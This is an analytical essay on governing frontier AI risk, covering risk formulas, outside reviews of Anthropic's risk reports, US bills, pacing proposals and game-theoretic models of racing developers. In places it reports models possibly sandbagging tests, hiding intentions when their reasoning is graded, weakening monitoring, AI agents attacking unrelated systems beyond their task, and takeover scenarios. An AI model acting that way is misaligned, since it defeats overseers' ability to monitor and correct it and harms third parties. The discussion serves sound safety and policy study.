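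Relying most on evidence about capability makes sense. If a model repeatedly fails at the steps a takeover would need, that is fairly direct evidence that it can't carry one out, provided it isn't failing on purpose. Evidence about alignment and monitoring is less direct, because alignment is largely judged from tests that the model may recognise, and monitoring from the misbehaviour that the monitors caught.

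But reassurance of this kind has an expiry date. Suppose the risk is roughly

c × m × (1 − s),

where c is the probability that a model could cause a catastrophe, m the probability that it would try if it could, and s the probability that safeguards would stop it. With invented values of 2% for c, 10% for m and 50% for s, the risk is 0.1%. If the next model is more capable and c rises to 40%, the risk becomes 2%, although its alignment and the safeguards are as good as before. To keep the risk at 0.1%, the safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of attempts.

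METR's other 2026 reviews of Anthropic followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the company's February report that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence, including its own tests, that appeared after the model's release and so came too late to inform the decision to release it.

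In November METR published two documents based on much wider access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the public version of its report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version expressed less confidence about this, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97, closer to two than most readers of the public version would have guessed.

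METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. For its October review, METR had seen little evidence and published all of it. Wider access let METR see much more by November, but readers had to take a larger share of its reasoning on trust.

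### Whether outsiders can verify compliance

Critics doubt that evaluators like METR can verify much. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

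METR's published criticism suggests that it is willing to embarrass the company, which partly answers the charge about independence. It also works with companies other than Anthropic, and Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) too. But all four companies took part by choice, and an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason not to offend too much. A legal right of access would remove that dependence. A bill proposed by legislators in Illinois would build on the Californian and New York laws by adding checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies.

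Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) calls it premature to talk of auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. No law can fix that quickly. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but models may simply have learned to do well on those during training. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accepted standards, but no such standards exist for loss of control, and Cotra thinks researchers can't develop them while the evidence stays hidden.

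Her objection is strongest against a certificate that a model is safe. Many narrower claims are easier to check. An outsider with access can verify whether a classifier is running, whether a company performed a test before release, and whether it reported an incident within the deadline. Such an audit might have caught the eleven-month classifier gap, but it could not have shown whether Claude was aligned.

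### Whether the reports are only paperwork

A 186-page report might still take up safety staff's time and reassure the public without making any model safer. Companies can also meet a duty to publish with vague assurances.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on Anthropic's report, goes through several of the company's admissions. Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. It had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring. Outsiders could hardly have discovered any of this themselves, and rivals can now check whether they have made the same mistakes.

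It is harder to find a decision that the risk reports and reviews changed. They have led to corrections, a wider search for incidents and a less reassuring estimate of the risk, but none of the outside reviewers had the power to stop a model. A report would clearly be worth the effort if a bad result automatically led to some restriction, but Anthropic removed that kind of commitment from its policy this year.

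### The pending US bills and the fear of capture

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend heavily on how the regulator used the power to block.
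- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer could no longer release first and argue about the safeguards afterwards, as OpenAI was free to do with GPT-5.5.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which seems to describe the Medicare breach. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

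Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist. That forecast may well be wrong, but a shorter delay for the simplest measures, such as incident reporting, would have few downsides.

The proposals also revive the fear of regulatory capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In one version, they exaggerate the danger so that governments will burden smaller competitors. Altman made a similar accusation against Anthropic in April, after it restricted access to its Mythos model. If a company wants to keep control of AI for itself, he said, "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that". Altman has an interest in saying this because OpenAI competes with Anthropic,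 but the accusation could still be true.

The state laws give this version little support. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most of the costs fall on incumbents rather than start-ups. A licensing system such as Schiff's could favor large companies, because they can afford lawyers and a long wait for approval that a small developer may not survive.

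Capture can also weaken rules. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in 2026. It would have overridden significant parts of state law and, by Calvin's account, made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz found some of its provisions stronger than those of the FRONTIER Act, but did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He also pointed out that the company had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than California passed.

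Both parts of Anthropic's record are consistent with a company that wants regulation and also wants to influence its terms. Legislators need some help from such companies, because few other people know how frontier models work. Legislators can rely on them less by paying for their own experts, as Britain has done with its institute, and by letting states go further than the federal rules.

Some critics consider all of these measures far too modest. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call light regulation of private companies "extremely unsafe" because it leaves them racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize.) A company could disclose everything, pass every audit and still build a catastrophically dangerous model if the rules allow it. Barnett and Scher therefore want governments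 to create the legal and technical means for a worldwide halt to frontier development before they agree on whether one is necessary.

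## Slowing development to gain time for safety work

Barnett and Scher want governments to be able to stop frontier development. Pacing, a milder proposal, would limit how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping progress. It belongs under premise 3 with technical safeguards and rules for developers, but it works less directly than either. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to learn or build something that reduces the danger.

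Extra time is sometimes clearly useful. UK AISI could not properly check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it, and a short delay might have given it enough time to do so. It is less clear how an extra year would help with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as detecting hidden goals that arise naturally in training.

### When delay lowers risk and when it raises it

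Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguished state risk from step risk, and Gan builds his 2026 model on the distinction. State risk is the danger per month at a given level of capability. Each month a model is in use, it has new chances to act against its developers' intentions, and people have new chances to misuse it. Step risk is the danger that comes with each gain in capability, however fast developers make it, because training a stronger model can itself go wrong.

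Slower progress means more months at each level, so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Without new safety knowledge, delay therefore makes things worse. With it, the total is roughly

(a × T + b) × k,

where a is the state risk per month, T the number of months, b the step risk, and k the fraction of the danger that remains after the extra safety research. The invented figures below compare an advance that takes 12 months at full speed with the same advance over 24 months.

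| | Mostly state risk | Mostly step risk |
|---|---|---|
| State risk per month (a) | 1% | 0.2% |
| Step risk (b) | 10% | 20% |
| Total over 12 months | 22% | 22.4% |
| Total over 24 months, with no new safety knowledge | 34% | 24.8% |
| Total over 24 months, if research removes a fifth of the danger | 27.2% | 19.8% |
| Total over 24 months, if research removes half of the danger | 17% | 12.4% |

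If the extra year removes a fifth of the danger, delay is harmful in the first case and helpful in the second. To break even, research has to remove about 35% of the danger in the first case but only about 10% in the second. (Adding the percentages somewhat overstates the totals, but it doesn't affect the comparison.)

Misuse is mostly a state risk, which builds up over time, since a criminal can try again every month that a model is available. A takeover by a newly trained system is closer to a step risk, which comes from the transition itself. People who worry mainly about takeover therefore have more reason to favour slowing development than people who worry mainly about misuse. Slower development also prolongs dangers that AI might help to remove, such as natural pandemics. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological progress can lower cumulative risk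 when staying at the current level of technology isn't safe.

### Why some developers changed their minds

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

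The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people asking for the ability to slow AI development were leading it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing mechanisms for this before the government gets involved. Asking for these tools did not commit the signatories to using them, which probably helps explain why so many employees of rival companies agreed.

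Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He was especially worried about monitoring, because OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, and its evaluations show that this is becoming less dependable. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. He also says that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, which is the competitive pressure the July signatories described.

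In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to solve alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in complicated ways, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

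Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI progress has become much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. The second is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Pachocki notes that the agents did not manipulate people, so part of their training worked. Amodei worries that a more capable group with the same faults could do far more damage. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

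That forecast is a personal judgement, and Amodei has a commercial interest in how any slowdown works. A slowdown that bound every company would preserve Anthropic's position, and he says coordination would avoid sacrificing commercial advantage. But he also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, when he could have blamed the incident on a competitor.

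Pachocki supports slowing down when necessary, but he notes that progress on alignment has generally depended on progress in AI itself. For example, developers could monitor written reasoning only once they had built models that reasoned in writing. If most safety knowledge arrives this way, slower capability research will also slow the learning that is supposed to justify the delay. In the formula above, T would rise while k barely fell. Amodei's case depends on researchers still having enough to learn from current models. That seems likely for the next year or two, given how many faults testers have recently found and can't yet explain, but it is less clear for a delay of ten years.

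### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
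2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. This needs government help, partly for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Embedding evaluators is meant to make a later promise to slow down believable, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to keep its own promise. Embedding them does not slow development by itself.

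ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises several agreements of increasing difficulty that Amodei describes for the global step. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress gives up little strategic advantage and could improve safety a lot.

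### Who pays for the safety work

More safety research needs more computing power, which has to come from other uses. Gan uses a model to examine whether a regulator should take it from customers or from capability research. The model starts with a developer using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, which Gan calls full speed.

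Capability F runs from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. It grows at the pace

φ(F) × (xK)^ε,

where K is total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) reflects how much the current model speeds up that research. In Gan's main scenario, K doubles every six months and F reaches 1 in 18 months. He sets ε to one half, so halving the research share slows progress by only 29%. To halve the pace, a regulator would have to cut the share by three-quarters.

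If the resources for extra safety research come from serving customers, customers get less service, but every new capability still arrives on its original date. If the resources come from capability research instead, progress slows. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each new level of capability, but exposure to state risk also lasts longer and customers wait longer for better models.

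Which option harms customers less depends on what happens to the research chips once F reaches 1. If they can all switch to serving customers, customers will have 95% of the computing power, so they lose a lot with every month of delay. If none can switch, because the data centres suit only training, customers keep 45% and lose little from delay. Gan puts the dividing line at 63.5%. Above it, customers lose less if the computing power for safety work comes from their share than if it comes from capability research, and below it they lose more.

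The answer also depends on how much computing power research uses at the start. Gan finds from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers, well above the 50% he assumed. At that share, capability research is the cheaper source even if all the chips can switch.

In the main scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator then diverts computing power from customers to safety research, taking more at the beginning because early knowledge protects against more of the remaining danger. Customers lose about two months' worth of service in total. The probability of catastrophe falls to 51%, or to 14% when Gan starts from 25%. In both cases the policy roughly halves the cumulative hazard H,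 under the usual conversion in which the probability is 1 − e^(−H).

These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the model also needs an assumed value for how much danger safety research removes. The model calculates what would follow if such research worked at a given rate, but premise 3 has to establish that it does.

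The result also supports pacing less than it might seem to, because this policy doesn't slow capability research at all. The best policy Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. Slowing down becomes more useful when customers have already given up a lot of service, or when capability research starts with a larger share of computing power, as it apparently does in the accounts he cites. The model therefore supports moving computing power into safety research more than it supports delay, at least at first.

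### How to measure the pace

Limiting the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure it. Computing power is the natural candidate because inspectors can count chips. But developers keep getting more capable systems from the same chips, so any fixed limit would gradually become less effective.

A limit could apply only to the computing power a company spends on improving capabilities. Companies would then have a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting work that is hard to classify as capability research, since they consider it worse to miss an activity that speeds up AI than to restrict a harmless one. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because it would leave companies no spare computing power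 for safety research or for giving outsiders access to models.

In November, Pachocki suggested another measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its loss over N pieces is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Pachocki proposes common limits, based partly on this measure, that developers would not cross until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

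*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on part of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

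The measure has a serious gap because it largely misses progress from later stages of training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from those later stages, including the shift to models that reason before answering. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done little to slow that progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale, so it is hard to know where a limit should go.

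Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might comply with the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other pacing proposals, and would include it alongside other measures.

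### Rivals abroad

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the first dangerous system might come from a developer that took no extra care. This is the most common objection to pacing, and ABC News reports that it is one reason the White House has resisted the idea. Gan represents the problem with a deadline that allows no capability to arrive more than 12 months late. Game-theoretic models of racing explicitly include the rival's choices.

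Amodei's second step is to use whatever lead the democracies have for safety work. If they are nine months ahead, they can spend up to nine months on it without falling behind. That time would be valuable, but the lead can be used only once, and it could disappear if a rival stole a model or found a better training method. Rivals also learn from the leading companies' products and published research, so slowing those companies would probably slow rivals too, though nobody knows by how much.

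Anything longer would require Amodei's third step. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. It is encouraging that the superpowers signed those treaties despite their deep distrust, but a speed limit on AI may be harder to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, and inspectors might count chips, but a better algorithm may exist only as a few files. A limit that left each side somewhat unsure of the other's compliance would still be better than none if neither could gain a decisive lead by cheating a little. But a little cheating might be enough to gain such a lead if AI can rapidly improve itself.

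### Defence and delayed benefits

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming better than people at breaking into computers, and defenders will need capable, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. But he says this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Much of the defensive work doesn't require faster AI progress. Pachocki describes a narrow window in which people can use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. They could still do this if the next generation of models came more slowly, and they would have longer to do it if attackers' models also improved more slowly. The case against a slowdown that binds only careful companies is much stronger, because attackers would get better tools while defenders waited.

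A slowdown also delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would result in about 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people now alive, the delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points.

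Pacing would easily meet that threshold if it works as its supporters hope. But delay could also raise the risk, as the table above illustrates, and then those lives would be lost with no gain in safety. Doctors and researchers could keep using existing models, so pacing would sacrifice only the additional good that the next models would have done.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise by AI companies to improve their products more slowly could look like one. A company may still slow down on its own, and Congress may order all of them to.

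On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Such statements are not in themselves an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need evidence that the companies made an arrangement. If they did, a good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would endanger the public.

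Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman says OpenAI can address safety without waiting for an exemption or new laws. Both may be right, since OpenAI needs nobody's permission to test its own models for longer, but an agreement between companies to limit how fast their models improve is legally much riskier. Guidance from regulators could make companies less nervous about sharing safety research, though private plaintiffs could still sue. A limit set by law would avoid this risk because the companies would not have to agree on it among themselves.

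### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think pacing is far from enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, but don't design its goals. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so they think a superintelligent system would probably pursue something its developers never intended. It would also have a reason to remove human interference and the ability to do it. Engineers couldn't learn from this failure as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

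They therefore want an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence. Governments would supervise advanced chips, restrict research into more efficient training, and enforce the ban against countries that refuse to join, using military force as a last resort.

In the formula's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the final step carries an enormous risk b, and that a year or two of research would leave k close to 1. If they are right, pacing only delays the catastrophe. Amodei thinks current models can teach researchers much of what they need, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from systems people can still control will apply to one they can't. Results such as the thirtyfold fall in covert actions give Amodei's view only limited support, because they come from models that could not have escaped their testers.

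One weakness in the argument for a halt is its assumption that researchers can't usefully rehearse the jump to superintelligence. If progress is gradual enough, they may be able to test each system on tasks only slightly harder than the last system's, and stop when the results get worse. Testing each step takes time, so this possibility supports pacing development more than continuing at the present speed. It also requires someone with the power to stop development, and no outside evaluator has that power today.

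A halt would work even if alignment research made no progress, but it would have to last, perhaps for decades, while computers improved and researchers found ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips. It would also leave existing models in use, with their state risk, and postpone the benefits of more advanced AI for just as long. The equipment for verifying a speed limit on AI development is most of what governments would need to verify a ban, so people who disagree about how far to go can still support building it.

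### What has happened since September

Outside access has advanced the most. Altman called Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators a "great idea", and OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors were a partial step towards it. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things the company would measure: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also said it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

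The federal government has not adopted the plan. Basu summed up the White House accord as an agreement to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Congress has not passed the SAFE AI Act, which would allow limits on the speed of AI progress.

Companies have at least begun to publish data that could be used to set a limit. Altman called OpenAI's loss figures the most important thing the company had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits, which remained only a proposal. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He is willing to work on shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, and he notes that loss doesn't depend on the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

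There is no sign yet that development has slowed. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Part of the work behind that estimate predates Amodei's September essay, so it can't show that his plan has failed. But OpenAI's figures include an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2, its newest released model on the chart.

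## Whether the work would be done anyway

Frontier developers already block dangerous requests, publish risk reports and let some outsiders test their models. Premise 4 is that developers and governments would not take all the useful measures without further attention. If they would, working on those measures or campaigning for them would change nothing, however well the measures work.

An effort's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a researcher builds a tool for finding hidden goals in AI models, and the tool lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If there was a 90% chance that someone else would have built it in time, her expected counterfactual effect is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The effect also depends on timing. If others would have built the tool in 2030, her work could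 prevent a catastrophe from a dangerous system that arrives in 2028 but might make no difference to one that arrives in 2032.

Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its size. Extra work on a neglected problem is usually more valuable because people tend to do the most promising work first. A rough rule is that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so each doubling adds the same amount. Under this rule, the tenth researcher adds about 100 times as much as the thousandth (ln(10/9) ≈ 0.105, compared with ln(1000/999) ≈ 0.001). The rule can fail in a very young field, where early researchers create tools that make later ones more productive.

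### The commercial case for safety

Companies have good reasons to make their products safe, since customers don't want to pay for a coding agent that deletes a colleague's files. The training method that Christiano and colleagues presented as safety research in 2017 spread to most chatbots because it made them more useful.

Accidents are also expensive for the company that has them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and put the compute overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. That is a lot for a company to take on while racing its competitors.

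Safety research has also spread well beyond the organisations that started it. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% at the two held by the summer of 2026. Known safety organisations or funders backed five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only about 150 of the 954 in 2026.

AI may eventually do most of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety or alignment research. If developers could run the equivalent of 100,000 safety researchers by 2028, then on the logarithmic rule, adding 1,000 people would produce as much progress as adding one person to a team of 100.

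The prospect of automated researchers is a good argument against doing research now that could wait for them. It is a weaker argument against work that people need before they can rely on those researchers, such as ways to check whether an AI's safety results are correct. Automation also makes capability research cheaper, perhaps sooner than it does safety research, because a benchmark score is easier to check than a claim that a model has no hidden goals. A company would still have to decide how many of its chips to use for safety research. OpenAI itself says that the possible benefits of rapid self-improvement don't necessarily mean the company should pursue it.

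It is also hard to say what companies would have done without people worried about the dangers of AI, because such people helped found both OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of them now run safety teams there. Some of the safety work that looks like a product of the market is therefore a result of this earlier attention. The argument that the work would be done anyway is more plausible for the next thousand researchers than for everyone who has worked on safety so far.

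### Who bears the harm

A company has a commercial incentive to prevent harm only to the extent that it expects to pay for it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Shareholders in a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion. If its model caused a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the loss would be $10 trillion even at a low value of $1 million per life. The shareholders would bear at most 5% of that loss.

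Safety research has the opposite problem, because much of its benefit goes to others. A company that discovers how to detect hidden goals and publishes the method protects the public, including its rivals' customers. The company pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it has reason to do less of this research than would be best for everyone. Governments have a similar reason to do too little. Britain pays for its AI Security Institute, but people everywhere benefit when the institute finds a flaw in a widely used model.

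Extinction is a partial exception. Executives and their families would die along with everyone else, so self-preservation probably restrains them. But it works only if they believe the danger is high, and the people who choose to build frontier AI are probably more optimistic than average. It also gives them little reason to stop if they expect a less careful rival to build the same system a few months later.

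### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers are competing for a market worth $100 billion to whichever gets there first. Each can either be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a developer that rushes beats a careful one 90% of the time. The winner's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if the winner was careful and a 25% chance if it rushed. A disaster leaves both developers with nothing.

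The table gives each developer's expected profit in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 47.5, 47.5 | 9.5, 67.5 |
| A rushes | 67.5, 9.5 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Whatever B does, A expects to earn more by rushing: $67.5 billion rather than $47.5 billion if B is careful, and $37.5 billion rather than $9.5 billion if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush. Each then expects to earn $10 billion less than if both had been careful, and the probability of disaster rises from 5% to 25%. This happens even though neither company is reckless or misinformed, and both already count a disaster as a total loss of profit.

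If rushing carries between a 47% and an 81% chance of disaster, a developer does better to be careful when its rival is careful and to rush when its rival rushes, so both can stay careful or both can keep rushing. Above 81%, a developer does better to be careful whatever its rival does.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help too. With the original risks, suppose a developer that caused a disaster also had to compensate outsiders for the damage. Mutual care would become stable once that payment exceeded $100 billion, and it would be the only stable outcome above about $233 billion. But a company that has just lost everything cannot pay this, so the threat would be believable only with insurance or money set aside in advance.

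### What the race models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the team is to avoid disaster. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner causes a disaster, every team gets zero.

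In a model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the closer the race, the less safety the leader can maintain and still win. Against a rival with a capability of 0.5 and no precautions, a team with a capability of 0.6 must keep its safety level below 0.1 to win, while a team with a capability of 0.9 can raise its level to almost 0.4. In the model, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, and when they know more about one another's capabilities. Each team chooses only once, so none can reward a rival for holding back.

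Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, rises at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. If the risk above the threshold is a constant λ, the results are:

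- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing, which here means advancing together no faster than safety does.
- When λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from the pattern alone.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff is what a single firm gains by racing when its rival will race regardless. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which the risk is equivalent to 0.9. Two firms that started level would each earn 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But if a leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival never slows,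 the leader earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

Self-interested firms can restrain themselves without a government when the danger is high enough, which partly supports the view that extra effort is redundant. But the firms have to know that the danger is high. If the true risk were 1.2 and both firms believed it was 0.4, they would race. Evaluators who measured the danger accurately could change what the firms did without having any power over them.

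Outside safety research can also affect the firms' behaviour. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so firms facing a constant risk of 0.9 would no longer race unconditionally. The model treats g as given, so it doesn't show who makes safety advance. It also leaves out all losses to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took them into account.

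Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide a new model until release builds a lead before its rival can respond. When the risk is moderate, pacing breaks down if the rival's response is delayed long enough. The same reasoning supports Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators.

Trust is a further obstacle. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that cannot restart once they stop. In the model, the risk comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

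If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at the latest when the percentage gain in profit from a little more development falls below the percentage chance that it causes a disaster. A firm that expected another month of development to raise its profits by 2% would therefore accept a 1% chance of disaster in that month. Taking that risk every month for a year gives an 11% chance of disaster. Even a monopolist would follow a similar rule, though it might stop sooner. Cooperation between companies can therefore leave far more danger than the public would accept.

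The firms may also doubt each other's rationality. If each thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Better transparency does not always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. At moderate trust, faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and that equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still. Clark concludes in *Import AI 468* that companies would need both to share information about their progress and to have ways to verify it.

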